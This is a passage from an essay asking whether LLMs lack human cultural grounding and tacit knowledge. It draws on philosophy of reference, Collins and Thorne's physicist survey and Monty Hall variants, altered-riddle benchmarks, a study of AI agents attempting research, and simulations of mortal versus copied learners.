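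The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four who proposed this view, develops it with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with her, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored up. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) says LLMs offer intellect rather than intelligence. He thinks they have learned nearly all the formulas and conventions of our written traditions, including many that even experienced writers have never put into words.

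This view supports both sides. A model can learn an unstated convention from examples, much as an apprentice does, if the convention affects how people write. It could then have a good deal of cultural grounding without a childhood. But a culture also needs people who add to it. Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They think people can add to culture because people observe a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. A machine that only passed culture on might never surpass the people whose work it passes on, even if it knew more than any one person.

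There is also a statistical reason to expect models to have trouble with anything new. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi explain that when developers train a model to do well on average, it gets better at common situations and worse at rare ones. Suppose that 99 questions in 100 are of a common kind. If a change raises the model's accuracy by one percentage point on the common questions and lowers it by 50 points on the rare ones, its overall accuracy still rises by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 points. Developers can correct for this by adding more rare examples, but they can't add examples of something that hasn't happened yet.

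Even so, old texts can yield new knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. According to one group, fish oil makes blood flow more easily; according to the other, blood flows less easily than normal in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers cold and numb. Swanson suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, which no one had proposed in print, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Farrell and colleagues themselves hope that large models will find connections that no individual could see. Models that did this regularly would add to the culture as well as store it.

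Developers also no longer train models only to imitate. Shalizi says basic training aims to reproduce the distribution of text in the corpus, but he adds in a footnote that one can deliberately aim for a different distribution. Rewarding a model for correct solutions does this, because an unusual answer gets the same reward as a common one if it is right. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that somebody found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture, about when one can reverse a map given by polynomials, had been open since 1939, so the answer wasn't in the existing literature.

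Chuma and colleagues still worry about such results. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people who get a proof from an AI often can't answer questions about it or give talks on it, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. They call such knowledge "rootless", because nobody has the unstated understanding needed to teach or extend it. Their proposed remedy calls for caution, since it includes their own computer memory. The complaint about rootless knowledge is reasonable, and it shows that a discovery can be on record for some time before it becomes part of anybody's culture, but the machine may still have made the discovery.

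*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the further worry that LLMs might preserve today's norms and biases by learning them, repeating them worldwide and so supplying the text that trains later LLMs. If an LLM had been trained on everything Europeans had written by 1700, its training text would have contained many defences of slavery and few attacks on it. If its output had then made up half of what people read, abolitionists might have had a harder time. How LLMs will affect cultural diversity is still an open question.

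### The dictionary and the ants

One might object that a model hasn't inherited any knowledge if its words don't mean anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than only for the people who use the computer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) repeats his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of shapes, finds only more shapes, and never reaches anything outside the dictionary.

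Harnad asked only how a computer's symbols could be about anything, not whether the computer could understand, as Searle had with his Chinese room. He had in mind programs like Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1968, which carried out commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world. SHRDLU's "red" stood for red only because Winograd had programmed the connection. Harnad was hopeful that the problem could be solved, and suggested combining symbols with a neural network.

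Nobody programs such connections into an LLM. It represents each word or part of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vector for "tea" ends up closer to the one for "coffee" than to the one for "gravel". But this relates words only to other words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's problem applies to vectors too.

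Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this question with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to walk in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Then a student called Luke sends a friend the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

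Yet Luke has never met Peano and knows of him only from one mistaken sentence in an article. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a word referred to whatever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

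This view is called externalism, because it makes reference depend on things outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known argument for it uses Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Speakers can also rely on living experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

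If an LLM learns "Peano" from the same sentence as Luke, its word has the same history as his, and neither Luke nor the LLM has to know that history. The sceptic is right that form alone can't determine what a word refers to, but the training text is more than form, because people wrote it about things.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that an LLM's words refer. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to the community, and they consider two reasons to doubt that it does. One is that members have to draw suitable inferences, such as "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". LLMs should be able to do that, since they learn connections between words best. The other is that a speaker has to intend to use the word as the community does. Ants obviously have no such intention, and children probably have it without being able to describe it. It is unclear whether an LLM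 has it.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words are about the world outside. But Izzy has a human brain, so he may have the intention that the LLM lacks. His case shows that someone isolated from the world can still refer to it, but leaves open whether an LLM has whatever else reference requires.

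### What does reference require, and what is it worth?

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that reference seems too thin if it is only a chain linking a model's output, through its training data and some person, to an object. If a parrot picked up the word "Peano" from a lecturer, a similar chain would link the parrot's word to Peano.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they set two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps indirectly. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. A bruise carries information about a blow, but it isn't about the blow, because bruises didn't evolve to carry that information.

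LLMs can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training often satisfies the second. Suppose some pattern of activity in a model carries information about whales. Developers train the model to answer questions accurately, and the pattern survives because it helps produce the answer that whales are mammals. Whether this answer is right depends on whales, not on what people usually write, so training has selected the pattern for its connection with whales. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only on lists of moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position on the board, because the position helps predict the next move.

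On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. An LLM's words don't gain new meanings just because engineers attach it to a robot, if its only job is to translate spoken commands into movements. They can gain new meanings when engineers train one system on images, bodily states and actions together, as some now do, because training then preserves the internal states that help the robot succeed.

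A reader of the post objects that engineers also tune simple devices, such as an oven's temperature controller, until they work well, and that people judge the success in both cases. He is right that the account may imply that the oven has a state that is about temperature. That sounds odd, but it does little harm if being about something doesn't require a mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say it doesn't.

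Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the whole approach. He holds that organisms achieve grounding when they encounter a world that matters to them, and that language relies on this contact without creating it. If he is right, LLMs have no grounding. But he also says that very basic minds have it, and those minds are no better than LLMs at physics or law. So this kind of grounding can't be enough to explain what people know that machines don't.

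*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from showing that a model's words refer, if this isn't evidence that it understands. We probably learn very little about whether machines can surpass people. Luke refers to Peano successfully even though he isn't good at logic. If an LLM's words refer, its mistakes are false statements rather than meaningless noise. That removes one reason to deny that it could know anything, but it doesn't show how much the model knows. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that the contents of its internal states could be partly or wholly alien, so it may even divide up the world differently from us.

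### Rules that nobody wrote down

Luke differs from a logician mostly in what he can do, and a logician can do many things that she can't explain. So to inherit her knowledge, a machine has to acquire some tacit knowledge. The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that LLMs can acquire such knowledge, in a sense of "tacit knowledge" that she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies.

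Davies developed Gareth Evans's example of a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences such as "Anna sings". One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, as a tourist learns phrases. Another has learned what each of the twenty words means. Both understand the same sentences, so their ordinary behaviour doesn't distinguish them. But if a head injury makes the second speaker forget "Anna", she will lose all ten sentences about Anna, while the first speaker might lose any one of them and keep the other nine. The second speaker tacitly knows a rule about "Anna", even if she can't state it, because a single state inside her explains how she understands all ten sentences.

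On this account, a system has tacit knowledge if it meets three conditions. We can describe its inputs and outputs as having meanings. Its internal states have some structure that corresponds to these meanings and affects what happens next. And wherever its behaviour follows a common pattern, that pattern has a common internal cause. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet these conditions. Budding argues that LLMs can, because of their design.

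One can test this by changing an LLM's weights and seeing how its output changes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a few weights in an LLM so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then treated the tower as a Roman landmark in sentences they hadn't used to make the change. This suggests that the LLM's various statements about the tower's location have a common cause. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to change what an LLM says about other facts that should change as well. An LLM may therefore be like the second speaker about some things and like the tourist about others.

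Budding's argument concerns what goes on inside one system at one time, so it doesn't answer Collins's worry about collective tacit knowledge, which changes as a community changes. An LLM trained at the end of 2019 might have had perfect tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of when colleagues shake hands. By April 2020 people in much of the world had stopped shaking hands, but the model would still have had the old rule in its weights and gone on recommending handshakes.

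A person who had spent those months at a polar research station would have made the same mistake, but she would have corrected it within a day or so because people would have backed away from her. An LLM with access to the news could also correct this mistake, since newspapers covered the change extensively. It would have more trouble with changes that nobody reports, such as how long a pause has to be before it becomes rude.

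### Learning from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that machines should rely less on what people have written. They say that human data can't take a machine far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of good data is running out. A machine that imitated the physicists of 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, test them and learn from the results.

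Silver and Sutton want machines to learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, as people do. The rewards would come from the results of what a machine does, whereas today developers often rely on raters who judge an answer without seeing what it leads to. A cake recipe, for example, would be rated by someone who had eaten the cake rather than by an expert who had only read the recipe. Their example of such learning is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then produced a hundred million more, with software checking each step.

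Chuma and colleagues point out that the checker in systems like AlphaProof verifies only whether a proof is correct. The system's sense of which steps are worth trying is stored in its learned weights, and nobody can put it into words. If they are right, AlphaProof has acquired something like a mathematician's intuition, much of it from its own attempts rather than from a community of mathematicians. This is good evidence that tacit knowledge doesn't always have to come from other people.

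The knowledge that Collins has in mind has to come from other people, because it is about them. For example, mourners can tell whether a joke at a funeral was in good taste, but no software can check this. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the world that a machine learns from can include people. They count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a reward from experience. A machine could likewise learn about jokes from how people react to them.

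It would learn slowly, though. A program can play a million games of chess against itself in a short time, but it would need a million evenings to attend a million dinner parties. Ten thousand copies that shared what they learned could attend them all in 100 days, if enough people invited them. Reactions are also an imperfect guide. For example, a waiter who learns only from his tips may become very good at flattery without getting any better at recommending wine.

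Machines could also learn from one another. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses whether AI could develop something like human cumulative culture, in which each generation learns skills from the last and refines them. This might work well in mathematics, where a proof is correct whoever finds it. Learning from one another wouldn't teach machines human manners, because a society of machines would develop its own.

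### An apprentice among physicists

Collins spent 45 years among the physicists who study gravitational waves, and once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist admitted that it was professionally done, but they decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in small groups, and that LLMs can't learn to make them because they aren't included in those conversations.

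The two allow that an LLM might pick up criteria similar to the physicists' from written sources, for instance because other physicists seldom mention the journal. But a rule that ignored everything seldom mentioned would also exclude every new idea at first, including the good ones. Physicists know that they might be missing an unknown Einstein, and they sometimes give even a wild idea a hearing if they respect the person who proposes it.

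Collins and Thorne concede that an LLM placed in a community of experts might pick up understanding from what people say, as Collins did. Like Collins, though, it would lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before the specialism. They say that people become members of a group through structured exposure, whereas an LLM's training data is haphazard. A student learns school physics, then university physics, then the customs of one field, and at each stage other members decide what she hears and correct her.

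They also think it would be dangerous to let LLMs learn from everything people say. Scientists keep cranks out of the conversation by controlling who belongs to it, and no one does this for the rest of human talk. But this is a reason to choose the conversations carefully, as in a good apprenticeship, not a reason to think that a machine couldn't learn from them.

A structured apprenticeship seems possible for a machine. Developers already decide what a model reads, and they could also decide the order. The physicists may be a greater obstacle. People in a small group speak freely because they trust each other, but a physicist who calls a rival's result rubbish over coffee might be more diplomatic in front of a machine that records every word, and the machine would then learn only from the guarded version.

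Collins and Thorne still conclude that LLM technology won't exceed human understanding, because new knowledge always begins in conversations that haven't reached the written record. This follows only if the machine has to wait for the written record. If it could take part in those conversations, as they concede it might, it would hear new ideas as early as anyone else and might contribute some.

### Do the differences belong to machines?

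Even a machine well placed to learn from people might be unable to. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven differences between how people and LLMs arrive at judgements, and say that making the models larger won't remove them. They may be right, but changing the models' design could still do so.

| Fault line | What people have and LLMs supposedly lack | Does it belong to machines as such? |
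| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Senses and social contact | No, a robot can have both |
| Parsing | Seeing a situation as a whole | No |
| Experience | Memories of events, and an intuitive grasp of objects and people | No known reason |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals of their own | Disputed |
| Causality | Models of causes | No |
| Metacognition | Awareness of their own uncertainty | No |
| Value | Something at stake | Partly a matter of how people treat machines |

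Their general argument is that an LLM only takes a random walk from word to word, following probabilities, and that nothing in the walk distinguishes truth from falsehood. This describes the output well enough, but not how the model arrives at the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. No computer could store a table of what follows each one, so the model has to calculate the probabilities. Being able to add would help it predict reliably what comes after "4,817 + 2,966 =". A walk from word to word could therefore depend on a model of the world, and researchers have to investigate whether it does.

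Some of the differences come from comparing the wrong things. Under "parsing", for example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person's understanding of a whole scene with an LLM's first step, which cuts up the text and may turn "therapist" into "the rapist". But a person's ear also first turns sounds into nerve impulses, which aren't yet understanding. In both cases most of the processing comes later. Engineers can also build models that read one character at a time instead.

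Under "grounding", Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that newer models take in images and sounds, but object that these models receive ready-made encodings and don't explore the world with a body. That is true of many models, but not of a robot that learns by handling things. Such a robot could also keep a record of what had happened to it, which would at least be a start on episodic memory. It could learn about causes too, as a robot arm could by pushing a cup off a table. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which LLMs did much worse when they had to reason about unfamiliar causes, but those results are evidence about the models tested.

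They say that LLMs lack metacognition entirely, since a model has to produce some output whether or not it knows the answer. But a model can output "I don't know", and there is evidence that models have some of the information needed to do so when they don't know the answer. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be correct, although they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task. So metacognition is a matter of degree, and people aren't perfect at it either.

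Motivation is a harder case. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, training with human feedback only adjusts a model's statistical tendencies and gives it no goals of its own. But natural selection also only adjusted our ancestors' tendencies, and we don't usually conclude that our goals aren't ours. If the difference is that people feel fear or desire, nobody knows whether being a machine rules out such feelings. Having them also wouldn't guarantee that people do better, since chess programs beat us without any desire to win.

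Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably not be impressed by this, because their main worry is "Epistemia", a condition in which people accept a plausible answer without doing the work of judging it. They say it can persist even when every answer is accurate. That may well be bad for us, but it doesn't rule out a machine with all seven deficiencies giving better answers than any human expert.

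The last difference, value, depends partly on how people hold others to account. A doctor who gives bad advice may lose her patients, her reputation and her sleep, while an LLM loses nothing. Courts already fine companies, even though a company can't feel remorse, so a society could perhaps find a way to hold machines to account too. Until it does, there will be some jobs that a machine can't do better than people, however much it has read. For example, it can't witness a will, though it may draft one better than any solicitor.

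## What happened when the claim of missing grounding was tested?

If LLMs lack something that people get from living in a society, there should be questions that people answer well and LLMs answer badly. Collins and Thorne offer a survey of physicists and a puzzle about goats as evidence for this.

### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

The survey is the one in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professor's attack on the standard design of their detectors. He asked why they wouldn't follow the paper up, and compiled a list of eight reasons:

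1. Their training had taught them to pay attention to some work and not to other work.
2. Something was wrong with the style, though it was hard to say what.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article, or anything similar by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The journal's authors and citations came from a small, closed circle.
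8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were out of date.

Collins drew the first reason from his study of how science works, and the physicists gave the other seven. They seem to have judged well, because in September 2015 the LIGO detectors, which have the design the paper attacked, picked up gravitational waves for the first time.

No LLM took part in this survey, so it shows how physicists decide what to read, not whether a machine would decide differently. Collins and Thorne expect LLMs to have trouble because physicists' reasons for their choices are almost entirely tacit. But a program could look up an author's record, or count how often a journal's authors cite each other. Collins and Thorne answer that somebody would still have to decide how much self-citation is too much, and wonder whether their own paper would fail the test, since it cites Collins so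 often. That is a good objection to a fixed limit, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need a fixed limit. Researchers could compare LLMs with physicists by asking both to choose among new papers from outside the mainstream, then checking a few years later who had chosen better.

### Monty Hall with glass doors

Collins and Thorne tested LLMs on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door she didn't choose to reveal a goat, then offers to let her switch to the remaining door.

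She should change. Her first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, so there is a 2/3 chance that the car is behind one of the other two doors, and the host has shown her which of those to avoid. Many people find this hard to believe. According to *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* (2018), about 10,000 readers wrote to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant to say she was wrong.

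In 2023 Colin Fraser put the puzzle to ChatGPT, which answered correctly. He then added that the doors were made of glass. The contestant could now see where the car was, but ChatGPT still advised her to switch. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online by then, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand, and not because the LLM had become better at reasoning.

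One of their own tests makes this doubtful. Collins went back to opaque doors, but added that the goats had left droppings as they were led in. ChatGPT got this version right too. People are unlikely to have discussed this version online, so ChatGPT probably carried something over from the glass doors, or from what it had learned about clues in general. Collins and Thorne admit that its success remains a puzzle.

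### After the apocalypse

In April 2025 they tried a version they had invented, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game. A contestant chooses box A, and the host opens box C and shows that it contains a goat. Should the contestant switch boxes?

All 20 LLMs in Collins and Thorne's panel advised changing to box B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only as incidental detail or to say that it made no difference. Collins and Thorne also received 14 answers from people. They discarded two that had no explanation and two from respondents who had started arguing about the original puzzle. The other ten respondents all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol.

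To work out the odds for someone who wants a goat, suppose that the host always opens a box with a goat in it, and chooses at random if both of the other boxes have one. If the car is in A, he opens C half the time. If it is in B, he always opens C, and if it is in C, he never does. So

P(car in A | host opens C) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

| Choice | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
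| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Change to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take C, if the host allows it | 0 | 1 |

The LLMs' advice would halve a hungry contestant's chance of getting a goat. One respondent wanted to take box C, which is the best answer if the rules permit it. Two others thought that A and B were equally likely to contain a goat. Collins and Thorne's prompt doesn't specify whether the host knew what was in C when he opened it. If he didn't, those two respondents would be right, as a calculation in *Quantum Entanglement in Time* (2020) shows.

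The difference between the people and these LLMs is too large to be luck. Even if we count all four discarded answers as failures, 10 of 14 people thought of the goat and none of the 20 LLMs did. If both groups had been equally likely to think of it, the chance that all ten mentions would come from people is about 1 in 131,000. This calculation treats the LLMs as independent, which they weren't, since half came from OpenAI and Google, but the difference is still clear.

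The prompt doesn't say what the contestant wants, but in the usual puzzle she wants the car. The version in *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* states that the goats "have no value to you", and *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010) assumes that no player wants to go home with a goat. An LLM that read "the Monty Hall game" this way was following that convention, though a better answer would have pointed out that the convention might not hold.

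The people also had a hint that the LLMs didn't have. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, then asked them almost the same question. Most of us would wonder why they were asking again, and the apocalypse was the only new detail. A fairer test would give the explanation to both groups or to neither.

### Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because newer LLMs have made the same mistake when the puzzle states what the player wants. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) put a car behind one door and sheep behind the other two. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the players want to win that sheep. The host, who knows nothing about the billionaire, opens a door the players didn't choose and shows them an ordinary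 sheep.

Here the players should keep their first door. If they have chosen the billionaire's sheep, the host is certain to show them the ordinary sheep. If they have chosen the car, he shows them the ordinary sheep half the time. If they had chosen the ordinary sheep, he couldn't have shown it at all. So the chance that they already have the billionaire's sheep is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Several of the LLMs said the players should switch.

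Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average score was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises but only 0.59 on 20 problems chosen because the intuitive answer tends to be wrong. The best score on those 20 was 0.84. The models solved well-known paradoxes almost perfectly, but did over 20% worse when given the same paradoxes as different stories. Avena and colleagues didn't test any people, but judging by vos Savant's 10,000 correspondents, people might not have done very well either.

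Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did test people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can be read as the day he arrived.

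| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine LLMs, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

About nine in ten of the LLMs' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for eleven LLMs on logic puzzles. The LLMs solved nearly all the original puzzles but did significantly worse than people on altered versions, often because they reproduced solutions that no longer fitted.

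Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases where so much has been written about a puzzle that an LLM gives the usual answer and misses a change in the question. They cite Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that somebody had put a *dead* cat into a box with a nuclear isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat.

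Fascendini and colleagues found direct evidence of overshadowing. They gave each LLM the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better an LLM could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to get the altered version wrong.

But an LLM that has memorised an answer doesn't necessarily repeat it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Gemini did better than the people on the altered versions. All nine LLMs answered with extended reasoning off and had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. In Avena and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning helped nearly every model with the counterintuitive problems. Some of the LLMs' failures on the riddles may therefore resemble the slips people make when they answer too quickly.

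Changing a puzzle's labels can affect an LLM's behaviour as much as changing the puzzle itself. In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) had an LLM play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. When the LLM knew which round was the last, it tended to betray its partner near the end. Liu measured this effect at about 0.89. It fell to zero when Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, which suggests that the LLM had recognised a famous game rather than worked out its strategy from the payoffs. Liu ran each version only three times, so this is limited evidence.

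### Could the account turn out to be false?

Collins and Thorne expected LLMs to handle the post-apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two of publication, because people would have discussed it. Developers might also add the answer by hand. They may well be right, but then a retest with their prompt would no longer tell us much, because failure would be attributed to missing grounding and success to people having supplied the answer.

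Collins and Thorne make the account testable by concluding that LLMs fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't discuss. Researchers could write new puzzles, keep them off the internet, and try them on successive generations of LLMs. If the later LLMs did better, discussion of those puzzles couldn't be the reason.

The altered riddles come close to such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47% of them right, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86%. Fascendini and colleagues wrote the altered versions themselves, so people are unlikely to have explained the answers online in the meantime. Google may have trained the newer model on other trick questions. But if that taught it to check whether a riddle really contains a trick, it learned a skill that carries over to new cases.

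Collins and Thorne are also running their own test. They asked a panel of LLMs whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had announced a large research effort on the causes of autism, and Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking the question to see whether the answers change as the literature does. If a flood of bad studies claimed to have found a link, developers did nothing to correct for it, and the LLMs still explained what was wrong with the studies, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only follow the balance of what people have written.

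They accept that better designs and training can improve LLMs, and claim only to have identified one class of improvements that comes from people. This is much more plausible than the claim that all improvement comes from people. But if some improvement doesn't, their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that LLM technology won't exceed human understanding.

If LLMs learn mainly from what people have written, they should do worst on questions about societies that write little online. In 2024 Junho Myung and colleagues tested this with BLEnD, a benchmark of about 52,600 pairs of questions and answers on everyday matters such as food, sport and holidays in 16 countries and regions. LLMs did better on cultures well represented online. The scores of GPT-4, the best model tested but now an old one, differed by as much as 57 percentage points between cultures. Few people could answer such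 questions about all 16 places, but a machine that surpassed people in all areas would have to answer questions about each place as well as the people who live there.

### Agents that could do everything except the research

Riddles test whether a machine notices what matters in a sentence or two. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it notices what matters over several days of scientific work, which is closer to what Collins's physicists did.

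They used agents, LLMs set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. The tasks came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the "personas" that LLMs adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

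The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help, although nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. But their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had started with, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

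Missing tacit judgement would explain a good deal of this. No textbook lists how many failed attempts justify giving up, or when a negative result is worth publishing. Students learn this from supervisors who tell them to go back and try again. The way the agents handled reviews also suggests that they lacked this judgement. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts did. But the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight, mostly responding by adding caveats. Someone who knew every rule of good research but had never seen a project fail might do the same.

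Missing grounding doesn't explain all of the failures, because the agents also broke rules that anyone could state. Both papers went over the nine-page limit. The agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent, and ignored instructions about how long to explore before settling on an approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what caused the main failure. Some think it was a lack of creativity, and others think the agents got stuck on their first conclusions.

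The test also had no human comparison. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a good programmer with no research experience might do no better than the agents in six days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways, though it did find a real dataset. They plan to test more papers and newer models, including Opus 5.

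One way to test whether the agents' problem is a lack of tacit judgement would be to have an experienced researcher talk to them for ten minutes a day. If a remark such as "that dataset is too small to show anything" rescued the project, the agents would have been missing the kind of guidance an apprentice gets. If they agreed with the remark but carried on as before, the problem would be something else.

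### A population that never has to teach

Liu approaches grounding by asking why people have a culture at all. Liu's answer is that every generation has to teach the next, because people die with knowledge they never stated and newcomers arrive knowing nothing. Machines can be copied, so they may never need to teach anyone.

Liu tested this idea with simulated populations of simple learning programs that try to match a hidden string of zeros and ones. A random guess gets about half the digits right. In one population, a program that dies passes its skill on to a copy of itself. In the other, its skill is lost, and its successor has only what earlier programs left in a shared store of limited size. Individuals in the two populations ended up about equally good at the task, with the copied programs scoring 0.93 and the mortal ones 0.92. Liu then gave each population's store to a group of beginners.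 Those with the mortal population's store scored about 0.93, while those with the copied population's store scored about 0.50, no better than chance.

This result is less dramatic than it looks, because it follows from the way Liu set up the simulation. The copied programs never wrote anything in the store, so the beginners had nothing to learn from. Liu acknowledges that the contrast is "structural", meaning that it comes from the conditions themselves.

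Liu also ran a version in which the programs could evolve a tendency to write things down, though doing so put them at some disadvantage. On average, the mortal programs didn't evolve to write much more than the copied ones, as they should have if mortality produced culture by itself. There was a weak effect at one level of difficulty and none at the next, apparently because beginners could work out the answer themselves within a lifetime. Liu concludes that when skills die with their owners, a population needs a culture to keep them, but that this need doesn't guarantee one will arise.

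A simulation like this can show that a mechanism would produce a certain effect under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold for real machines. One condition clearly doesn't hold, since developers can copy an LLM and have it write notes, programs and papers that others can use. The simulation also doesn't test Liu's most interesting suggestion, that newcomers bring new ideas because they have to begin again. The hidden string has only one right answer, so a newcomer with a different idea would be wrong.

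Even if copied machines had no culture, this would not stop them from surpassing people at a task. In Liu's simulation, the copied programs did the task as well as the mortal ones.

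## Have machines surpassed humans in all areas, and could we tell?

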